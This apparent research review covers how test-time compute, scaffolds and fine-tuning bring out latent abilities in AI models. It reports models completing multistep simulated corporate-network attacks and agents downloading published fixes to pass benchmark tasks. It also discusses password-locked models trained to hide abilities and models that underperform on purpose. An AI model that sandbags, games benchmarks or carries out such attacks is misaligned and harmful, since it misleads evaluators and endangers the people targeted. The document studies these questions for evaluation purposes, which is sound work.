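McFadyen and colleagues measured how many points each model gained per tenfold increase in tokens, from when it first began to solve tasks until its curve flattened. They then compared these slopes with release dates using a rank correlation, which is 1 if every newer model has a steeper slope than every older one and 0 if there is no pattern. The correlation was strong on the capture-the-flag cybersecurity tasks, at 0.94. The pattern is plausible in mathematics and command-line work, since the correlation was 0.60 on both FrontierMath and TerminalBench. With six models, that means the newer model had the steeper slope in 12 of the 15 possible pairs. The correlation was only 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro and close to zero on Humanity's Last Exam and HealthBench.

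Newer models outperformed older ones mostly by solving harder tasks and by solving them more consistently. Token efficiency explains less of the improvement, since newer models used fewer tokens per solved task on only four of six benchmarks. They also gained less from restarting. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did worse when they split the budget into ten short runs than when they used it all on one.

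Tillman (2026) offers an explanation in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*. Developers train reasoning models with up to some maximum amount of computation per task. Early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 seem to have stopped improving past that maximum, while some recent models keep improving well beyond it. Tillman calls this "compute extrapolation" and thinks developers began to master it only within the past year. If he is right, a developer may sell a model that performs better on a very long run than it ever did in training, and nobody would know until someone paid for such a run.

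Giving an older model more tokens does not make it equivalent to a newer one, however. According to *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, models trained with more computation score higher at any given token budget.

### Time horizons and simulated attacks

AISI also expresses the effect as time horizons at 80% reliability on its capture-the-flag tasks. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthens the horizon at the frontier from roughly 2 hours to 14, and for one recent model from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. Among models released over the preceding year, the trend in time horizons is about 60% steeper at the larger budget. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had used the smaller budget to estimate a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. If the trend were 60% steeper over that whole period, the doubling time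 would be about 2.9 months.

The 14-hour figure is much less certain than the direction of the change. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, which is hard to reconcile with a two-hour horizon at that budget. The two-hour figure may reflect a trend line through several models rather than the strongest one. AISI had earlier found that without the 2.5-million-token limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. It kept the limit to compare models over time, and acknowledged that this understates what they can do.

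Models have more room to improve on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that they must attack in many linked steps. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) gave models up to 100 million tokens to attempt The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take an expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Mythos Preview also completed another range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

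NIST, the American standards agency, later tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on The Last Ones with the same limit of 100 million tokens. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. If its true success rate is one in ten, an attacker who ran it ten times would have about a 65% chance of at least one completion, which can't be inferred from the average of 17 steps. However, these networks have no active defenders, and the model starts with access to the network, so the scores are weak evidence about attacks on well-defended companies.

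### Feedback that users may not have

A model that is told whether each answer is correct can keep trying. Most users can't give it this feedback because they don't know the answer themselves. In the experiment by McFadyen and colleagues, larger budgets raised scores on Humanity's Last Exam by 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without, so about half of the gain with feedback seems to depend on having an answer key. On FrontierMath, feedback made almost no difference (11.9 points with it, 11.4 without).

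Even the runs without feedback were scored generously, because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct, whereas a real user would have to pick one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell furthest on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one. SWE-Bench Pro was the exception. Models that reached a correct answer there kept it, so a user who took the last answer would get the benefit.

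How much a larger compute budget helps depends on whether the user can check the work. A programmer can run tests, and a mathematician can sometimes have a computer check a proof. The cybersecurity results all come from runs in which the model learned whether it had succeeded, which is fairly realistic because an attacker usually knows whether an attack has worked. Such feedback is much less realistic for a patient who wants a diagnosis.

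### What the extra tokens cost

An ability that most people can't afford to use would not count towards their overhang, but prices so far are modest. In March 2026, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI ran with the security company Irregular. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Most of Irregular's runs cost under $20, though some of the hardest approached $100.

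The expense grows quickly after that, because each doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model might succeed 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points per doubling. At that rate, going from 30% to 60% would take about 2.4 billion tokens per run, which could cost up to $2,900 at the prices AISI paid. Running 71 tasks five times each could cost an evaluator a million dollars, while an attacker with one target would pay for only one task.

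Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. With a tiny budget this cost is very high, because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again when most of the extra money goes to runs in which the model has already made a fatal mistake. The lowest point is a sensible budget for someone who wants results cheaply, but an evaluator who stops there could miss what a rich and determined attacker could do.

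Whether a run is expensive also depends on the size of the task. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, points out that computation per task has grown partly because models are doing larger tasks. A $60 run is expensive compared with an ordinary chatbot reply, but very cheap compared with 20 hours of an expert's time.

Cost is already a practical problem for evaluators. AISI's *Optimal stopping* (2026) notes that some frontier evaluations need hundreds of millions of tokens, while rapid releases leave less time to run them. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the machine-learning conference ICML, Brown proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against computation rather than single scores. Readers could then at least see whether performance was still rising when the budget ran out. AISI is also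 trying to predict performance at large compute budgets from cheaper runs, though such a prediction could easily miss a task that a model solves only after 30 million tokens.

### One long run or several

A single long run isn't always the best use of a large budget. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as packing shapes into the smallest space, with up to 100 million tokens per run. These problems have no perfect answer, so an agent can keep improving its score. The paper compared progress across problems using Elo ratings, the chess system that converts wins and losses into a single number.

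They compared the agents with a very simple strategy, which is to start afresh each time and keep the best attempt. Suppose one group contains $n$ independent attempts and another contains $m$. The best attempt overall is equally likely to be any of them, so it belongs to the first group with probability $n/(n+m)$. In the Elo system, a rating advantage of $\Delta$ corresponds to winning a share $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$ of comparisons. Setting the two equal gives

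$$\Delta = 400 \log_{10}\frac{n}{m}.$$

Restarting from scratch therefore gains 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the problem. An agent that learns from its earlier work should do better. Several of the four agents did at first, but in the pooled results all four gained less than 400 points per tenfold increase at the largest budgets, so a new attempt was worth more than continuing the old one. On one packing problem, Liu and colleagues divided 100 million tokens among three runs and gained 264 points over a single long run, enough to win about 82% of comparisons. Three runs also beat ten shorter ones by 355 points.

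McFadyen and colleagues found something similar with a fixed total budget. Ten shorter runs solved 61% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, counting a question as solved if any of the ten succeeded, against 42% for one long run. The gain on HealthBench was larger, at 28 points, but some of it is probably luck. The model that graded HealthBench answers made large random errors, and the best of ten noisy scores tends to be too high. McFadyen and colleagues argue that the errors cancel out on average, but they don't cancel out when only the best score is kept.

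In the programming contests that Liu and colleagues used for comparison, the agents levelled off within a day, while the strongest human contestants kept improving for several days and overtook them. The agents probably fall behind partly because they lack ability, since they fail to build on what they have learned about a problem. But they also lose detail each time the software condenses their history to fit the context window, and better software might preserve more of it.

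## What changing the software around a model does

Claude Code and Codex are software scaffolds that Anthropic and OpenAI offer mainly for programming work. Liu and Han (2026) note in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that popular scaffolds have more than two releases a day. If better scaffolds brought out much more of a model's ability, many scores measured with older or plainer software would be too low. Published comparisons seem to disagree about this. Some find no measurable gain, while in one case a model's score nearly doubled.

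### One task, step by step

Scaffolds differ in detail but run roughly the same loop. In the notation of *MedicalHarness* (2026), slightly simplified, step $t$ of a task is

$$c_t = C(s_t), \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid c_t), \qquad (o_t, s_{t+1}) \sim U(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the task (the history, files and remaining budget), $c_t$ is the text that procedure $C$ builds for the model $\pi$ to read, and $a_t$ is the model's action. Procedure $U$ executes the action and returns the result $o_t$ and the new state.

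A lot can depend on how the software executes an action. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had the model Kimi K3 move a text box to the left of an image, once in the openJiuwen scaffold and once in the PI scaffold. In openJiuwen, the model's first two attempts to run a script in the image editor GIMP crashed, and the software returned the errors to the model. The model then moved the script into a file and simplified it, but this third attempt left out the instruction that closes GIMP, so the program waited indefinitely for more input. openJiuwen stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. The model worked out what was missing, found that GIMP had already written the image, checked it pixel by pixel and finished in 11 minutes.

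In PI, the model made the same mistake. PI sets no default time limit on commands, so the model received no reply, and the run ended after 40 minutes with no image. The run is little evidence about Kimi K3's ability to recover, because the model had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The scores alone would therefore be misleading if read as showing that it could do the task in one scaffold and not in the other. It was also a bit lucky in openJiuwen, since the stuck command had already produced the image.

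METR's ReAct scaffold runs this loop in its simplest form. In METR's other main scaffold, Triframe, one copy of the model suggests a strategy before each action, several copies propose actions, and several more rate the proposals. The software executes the highest-rated one. With three proposers and two raters, for example, each action would take six calls to the model instead of one. A rater might notice the missing instruction before the software ran the script, but the software would still need a time limit for commands that hung anyway.

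### Claude Code and Codex against plainer scaffolds

Some readers suspected that METR's time horizons were too low because METR used its own general scaffolds rather than the specialised products. In February 2026, METR checked this by comparing Claude Code with ReAct for Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex with Triframe for GPT-5.

METR tested the differences with a bootstrap, which redraws the recorded results at random many times and recalculates the comparison each time. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what we would expect if they were equally good. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. The second result favors Triframe, but neither difference is statistically significant.

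Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task, and its results in Claude Code had not clearly levelled off by that point. METR therefore repeated the measurement with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

The products may have done no better because companies design them mostly for people who check in as the work proceeds, whereas METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user to respond. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once assessed its solution as poor at the last step of its plan, but submitted it anyway. METR also thinks that small changes to its set-up could moderately improve the products' results. The test is therefore fairly good evidence against a large gain for these two models, but it could have missed a small one.

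GPT-5 gained much more from Codex on the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 than in METR's comparison. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that it scored 49.6% in Codex and 33.9% in mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. These scores come from a leaderboard, not a controlled experiment. The baselines also differ, because METR compared Codex with a scaffold it had developed for reasoning models.

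### How much of the difference is chance

A model's output is partly random, so the same model in the same scaffold can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Most comparisons of scaffolds don't account for this variation. Liu and Han measured it by running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, then repeating some of the runs unchanged.

SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix real software bugs. On its 45 hardest tasks, changing the scaffold (the software around the model) changed the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same as repeating a run in the same scaffold. Changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, the average difference between Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models was 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

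Results from a single run can be misleading. With the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other on the first run of the larger set. On the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. Over both runs combined, the difference was 1.8 points and was not statistically significant.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), an ICML workshop paper, found a similar pattern with other software. Vats and Golev ran two models in three open-source scaffolds (Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands) on 50 command-line tasks. Within each model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the largest difference ran from 0 to 18. With only 50 tasks, the study can't rule out a difference of 18 points, but it gives little reason to believe there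 is one.

### Differences in cost

The same experiment found a far larger difference in token use. Vats and Golev divided all the tokens a model used, including those used on failures, by the number of tasks it solved. Qwen 3.6 Plus used about 28,000 tokens per solved task in Goose and 1.15 million in OpenCode, roughly 40 times as many. The ratio was nearly the same for the other model.

Part of that ratio may come from differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's total is about 13,500 tokens per attempted task, or 750 per turn, which is very little for an agent that rereads its instructions and history at every turn. Even mini-SWE-agent, the lightest scaffold in Liu and Han's experiment, sends about 800 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with each step, before any history. Goose's count may therefore leave out much of the rereading. Vats and Golev also list differences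 in token accounting among the likely causes.

Liu and Han's costs are easier to compare because they applied one price list per model to each run's token counts. The most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Claude Code was the most expensive with that model, partly because it sends 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts, compared with 36 for OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. Short instructions don't guarantee low costs, though. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens of the three scaffolds because the model took 141 steps in it, compared with 104 in Claude Code.

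*Just a Wrapper?* (Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, 2026) found an even larger cost difference in data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares models, scaffolds and benchmarks on a common system. The leaderboard began with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), and Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed a later version with 18 models. Many of the benchmarks have both a general scaffold and a specialised one. In the strongest cases, moving from the general scaffold to the specialised one made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They compare this to two years of progress, since the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year.

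Gundlach and colleagues found cost gaps of up to a hundredfold between scaffolds on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of published papers. For each scaffold, they drew a curve through the cheapest results at each level of accuracy and then compared the curves, so the points they compared may belong to different models. On the benchmark's leaderboard, no model at a given setting costs more than about six times as much in one scaffold as in another. The largest ratio is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 22% at a cost of $182 in one scaffold and 4% at a cost of $30 in another. The listed costs don't include the discounts that providers give for rereading text the model has already processed, which can be a large part of an agent's bill.

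Threefold or fourfold differences in cost still matter for the overhang, because it depends on what an actor can afford. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra solved 60% of a set of hard command-line tasks in the PI scaffold at $4.66 per task, and 52% in DeepSeek's scaffold at $19.94 per task.

### Do scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues also report that scaffolds explain more of the variation in their data than models do. They first predicted each score from the benchmark and the price of the run, which together accounted for about half of the variation (an adjusted $R^2$ of 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the prediction more than adding the identity of the model did.

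This claim is weaker than it sounds. Better models tend to cost more, so price may already account for some of the difference between models. Most of the specialised scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so the estimated effect of each has to fit only that benchmark, while a model's effect has to fit all of them. Liu and Han's experiment, which changed one thing at a time, gave the opposite ranking. Changing the model altered twice as many outcomes as changing the scaffold.

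The leaderboard analysis is more convincing on the narrower point that scaffolds can change how models rank. On GAIA, a benchmark of questions that need web searches and files, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping the same order when both moved to the other scaffold, compared with 50% if the order were random.

### The jump on CORE-Bench

On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the leaderboard's standard scaffold. After Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the leaderboard team, ran the model in Claude Code, the team confirmed a score of 78%, and the total cost fell from $169 to $87. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the team's December 2025 account, also reports marking errors in eight tasks and a ninth task that had become impossible because a dataset was no longer online. Correcting these problems raised the score to 95%.

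Of the 53 points between the first and last scores, about 36 came from changing the scaffold and about 18 from correcting the grading (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding). Only the Claude Code run has a corrected score, so the 42% might rise if someone regraded the CORE-Agent run. Comparing 42% with 78% is still fair because both scores use the original grading. The difference, 16 tasks out of 45, is too large to be explained by luck.

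Other Claude models had very different results under the original marking:

| Model | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42% | 78% |

The leaderboard team suggests that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well in Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models but hindered stronger ones. METR's result favours the second explanation, because the same model did no better in Claude Code than in a simple loop. Opus 4.5 also scored lower in CORE-Agent than the older Opus 4.1, which supports the same explanation. METR used different tasks, so this isn't conclusive, but the 36-point difference is probably due more to CORE-Agent suiting Opus 4.5 badly than to any special strength of Claude Code.

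*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) found differences of up to 28 points between three scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.7. Some of the difference may come from the tools, because the simple loop had a different set from the other two scaffolds. The figure also leaves out runs that a software defect ruined, and the gap is 14 points if those runs count as failures. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on the scaffold.

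### Why one scaffold suits one model

Li and colleagues compared 66 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, the scaffold determined which of two leading models came out ahead:

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57% | 49% |
| DeepSeek Harness | 35% | 52% |
| PI | 30% | 60% |
| openJiuwen | 41% | 54% |
| The developer's own | 49% (Claude Code) | 56% (Codex) |

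Each task counts once, and Li and colleagues did not measure how much results vary between runs, so the smaller differences may be chance. Claude's drop from 57% to 30% is less likely to be. Models did not always score highest with their developer's own scaffold. Claude did best with Claude Code on the other two benchmarks, but GPT-6 Astra never did best with Codex.

The transcripts show that the effect of a scaffold's defaults depends on the model's habits. PI has no default time limit on commands, and across two of the benchmarks, 34 runs in PI ended with the model waiting for a command that never returned. This hurts GPT-6 Astra less because it sets its own time limit on more than half of its commands in PI. OpenHands stops a run when the model repeats the same failing action. This rule ended 55 runs, including 48 in which Kimi K3 kept sending an edit command without the text to insert.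 Kimi K3 avoided this error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing and editing files.

Liu and Han found few clear scaffold effects, and they traced one to an equally small cause, the way scaffolds handle responses that hit the maximum length. Claude Code prompts the model to continue, but OpenCode does not. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode than in the other two scaffolds on the larger task set, and OpenCode lost 33 tasks after responses were cut short. When Liu and Han raised the maximum on the affected tasks, successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, though the increase was not statistically significant. With another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks.

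Some models seem to be much less sensitive to the choice of scaffold than others. *PolyWorkBench* (2026) reports that scores varied by 22.5 points across four scaffolds for Claude Opus 4.8, and by less than 1 point for GLM-5.1. An evaluator can't know in advance how sensitive a given model will be. Gundlach and colleagues advise anyone who wants a model's maximum to run it in several scaffolds and take the best score. This fits the definition of the overhang, which also uses a maximum, but the best of several single-run scores will tend to be inflated by luck, so the top-scoring combination needs to be run again.

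Evaluators also need to check how a scaffold raised the score. In Liu and Han's early runs, agents had web access, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off web access. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard excluded one scaffold because of leaked data.

### Which tasks benefit

Liu and Han's tasks mostly need small changes to existing software, and models may have been trained heavily on that kind of work. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent on several kinds of programming task. On repairs to existing software, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with an older Qwen model to 2.7 with the newest. On ProgramBench, where the model must build a whole program that behaves like an existing one, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode, by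 7 to 9 points.

Hu and colleagues then added parts to mini-SWE-agent one at a time and measured the change in the ProgramBench score for two models, Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Addition | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.6 | +3.5 |
| Helper agents designed for this kind of task | +5.9 | +4.5 |
| Automatic shortening of the history | −4.9 | −3.9 |
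| All the additions together | +7.4 | +6.2 |

The last row also includes planning, written guidance and general-purpose helper agents. Shortening the history cut the text the models read by 54% and 77%, but it seems to have removed details they needed later. This problem also affects long runs with large token budgets.

The most useful additions changed how the models studied the original program. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max in the plain scaffold tried the original program 133 times but passed only 25% of the tests. With all the additions, it tried the program 43 times and passed 68%. In another task, it tried the program only 3 times before it started writing, and passed 62% of the tests. With the additions, it tried the program 45 times and passed 75%. But Hu and colleagues ran all the models with their reasoning mode switched off, and a model that reasons before it acts might need this help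 less.

### Compute-equivalent gain

In 2023 researchers already wanted a common unit for improvements like these, since five points on one benchmark may be much harder to gain than five on another. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, chose training compute as the unit. Suppose a model trained with compute $C$ reaches a score $p^*$ once someone adds a scaffold, a tool or a better prompt. Let $C'$ be the compute needed to train a model that reaches $p^*$ without the addition. The compute-equivalent gain is

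$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}.$$

Davidson and colleagues give the example of LATS, a scaffold that searches through many possible actions, tests the resulting code and has the model reflect on failures. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 in LATS outscored GPT-4 with an ordinary prompt containing a few solved examples. They estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train GPT-4 as GPT-3.5, so the gain from LATS was equivalent to increasing GPT-3.5's training compute more than tenfold. But LATS used about 80 times as much inference compute per problem.

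Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had gains above 5. They took the scores from other people's papers and had low confidence in individual estimates. They pointed out that the measure fails when a model can't do the task without a scaffold, which is now true of most agent benchmarks.

The 2026 experiments make it harder to assign a single gain to a scaffold. Davidson and colleagues knew that gains varied with the task and the size of the model, but in the newer results the same scaffold helped one model and hindered another of similar ability. OpenCode lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score, so its gain for that model, relative to the alternative, was below 1.

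The baseline has also changed. The gain of more than 10 for LATS was measured against a bare prompt, where the model had no tools and could not test its code. METR, and Liu and Han, started from simple loops that already let the model run commands and read the results. Replacing those loops with a commercial product usually made no measurable difference to success, which corresponds to a gain close to 1.

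## What further training brings out

Fine-tuning trains a finished model a little more, usually on examples of one kind of task. Unlike prompts, larger budgets and scaffolds, it changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers set in training that determine how the model responds. In experiments, fine-tuning has brought out abilities that ordinary prompts did not, sometimes after a single example.

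### Why training can reach what prompts miss

A language model learns from both good and bad text, so when asked a programming question, it may be about as likely to write a clumsy program as a good one. A prompt can make a good program more likely, but only if someone finds the right wording. Fine-tuning avoids that search because the training software compares the model's predictions with a good answer, token by token, and adjusts the weights to make that answer more likely. If the model already writes good programs in some contexts, a small adjustment may be enough to make it write them in most.

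Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on worked examples of the task, called demonstrations. Reinforcement learning trains it by trial and reward, which requires a way to recognise a good answer but no demonstrations.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common ways for developers to test for a dangerous ability. They can prompt a "helpful-only" model, a version without the usual training to refuse, which is convenient because the same model can be used for many tests. Or they can fine-tune a model for the particular ability, which takes more work but gives a better estimate of the upper limit. If a model still fails after training on good examples of a task, a cleverer prompt probably won't help either, and an argument that the model lacks the ability needs this kind of evidence. However, the estimate misses gains from tools and scaffolds, and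 from very large training runs that teach a model something new, as *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) points out.

### Models with a password

Nobody can check whether fine-tuning has brought out all of an ordinary model's hidden ability, because nobody knows how good the model could be. Greenblatt and colleagues got around this by hiding an ability themselves. They trained a strong model to give strong answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. For programming, a DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. They then fine-tuned the strong model without the password and compared its score with the score it got when they supplied the password.

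On programming and mathematics problems, training on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer carries much less information than a whole program. Training on one subject often unlocked the others, even when each subject had its own password.

Poor demonstrations worked much less well. When the examples came from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked model surpassed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, however many examples it had. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens an evaluation in which Anthropic looked for dangerous abilities in Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. The same problem would arise whenever a model's ability exceeds that of the available demonstrators.

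Reinforcement learning also brought out some hidden ability without good demonstrations. In one method, the model wrote 640 solutions, trained on the best 64, and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs, but it did badly in mathematics. There, the locked model was imitating a very weak model and hardly ever produced a correct solution, so there was almost nothing to reward.

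These abilities were probably easier to recover than naturally hidden ones, because Greenblatt and colleagues had just trained the strong model on the task and a simple password controlled whether the ability appeared. To see how much this mattered, they trained some very small models from scratch with the lock in place. Those models needed two to four times as many demonstrations, still a small number.

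In *The Elicitation Game* (2025), Hofstätter and colleagues made the hidden ability harder to recover by using circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activity on chosen material, as well as ordinary password training. Prompting recovered the ability on multiple-choice questions, but activation steering, which adds a pattern to the model's internal activity while it runs, did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model. In both of these experiments, researchers had hidden the ability, so the results provide little evidence about a model that is itself trying to underperform.

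### How little training it takes

Researchers can test whether training revealed an ability or taught it by limiting how much of the model the training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports experiments that trained only a small number of randomly chosen parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. In a model with 7 billion parameters, 10,000 is about one in 700,000. A change that small can't store much new knowledge, which suggests that most of the ability was already there. Some of the early gain may only be the model learning the expected answer format, since a correct answer in the wrong format usually scores zero.

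Another approach measures how much information the model takes in. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, define

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left(\ell_i - L\right).$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's error on example $i$ just before it trains on that example, and $L$ is the trained model's average error on new examples. Both are in bits.

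Suppose two models answer yes-or-no questions. At first both are guessing, which is an error of 1 bit per question, and after training both have an error of 0.1 bits. The first model reaches 0.1 bits after one example, while the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples. Summed over training, the error above that final level is 0.9 bits for the first model and about 450 bits for the second. Their answers before training would have looked equally random, but the first model very probably had the ability already, and the second had to learn it.

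*Bits That Count* applied this measure to several model families, on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an existing ability took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a comparable level, and in many cases a few bits from one example were enough. The measure depends on the training method as well as the model, and an evaluator has to run the training to calculate it. It is still useful as a warning, because if a model's score on a dangerous task jumps after three or four examples, other people could probably produce the same jump.

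### Fine-tuning without human labels

Good demonstrations are hard to come by when a model is better at the task than the people testing it. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without human answers altogether. They gave a model a set of claims to label true or false and searched for the set of labels $D$ with the highest value of

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D).$$

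$P(D)$ is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum both being labelled true, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. $I(D)$ is necessary because calling every claim true would make the labels very predictable. The search starts with about eight random labels and adds or revises them one at a time, mostly keeping the changes that raise $U$. The model then trains on the labels it has produced.

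This method worked as well as training on the correct labels for judging mathematical solutions and spotting common misconceptions. On judging which of two chatbot replies was better, it beat training on labels from human annotators. Wen and colleagues also tested it on a task where models far outperform people, guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right 60% of the time, while the model reached about 80%, the same as when it was trained on the correct labels.

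The method can't find a distinction that the model wouldn't tend to make on its own. When Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun, the model did no better than chance at identifying the preferred poems. Most of these experiments tested whether a model can judge an answer, which is often easier than producing one. Wen and colleagues also used such judgements to train a chat assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. It matched a version trained with human labels on average, but scored lower on mathematics and programming.

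### Counting attempts with pass@k

Developers now use reinforcement learning on a large scale to train reasoning models, and researchers disagree about whether it gives models new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Much of the argument rests on a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then for one problem

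$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Take a test with two problems. Before reinforcement learning, the model (called the base model) solves problem A in 5% of attempts and problem B in 1%. Afterwards it solves A in 80% of attempts and never solves B. The average scores are:

| Attempts | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 40% |
| 10 | 25% | 50% |
| 256 | 96% | 50% |

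The trained model is far better for someone who wants one answer, but it can solve only one of the two problems. The base model can solve both if it gets enough attempts.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained further by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained versions solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models solved more with many attempts. On the mathematics benchmark Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts. On a set of contest problems, the base model could also solve almost every problem that the trained model could.

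Lucky guesses could produce the same pattern. Answers in that contest, the AIME, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's reasoning on the hardest AIME problems it had answered correctly. In five of the six clear cases, at least one solution was sound. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

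Their results also suggest that reinforcement learning leaves much of a base model's ability unused. In one comparison of six training methods, the trained models scored more than 40 points lower with one attempt than the base model did with 256 attempts. As with repeated submissions, a user benefits from the extra attempts only if they can pick out the correct answer.

### Replies to Yue and colleagues

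Part of the pattern follows from how the training works. In GRPO, a common method, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and attempt $i$ gets the weight

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average and $\sigma$ is its spread (plus a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero). Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely. If every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the problems just beyond a model's reach are therefore the ones it can't learn from.

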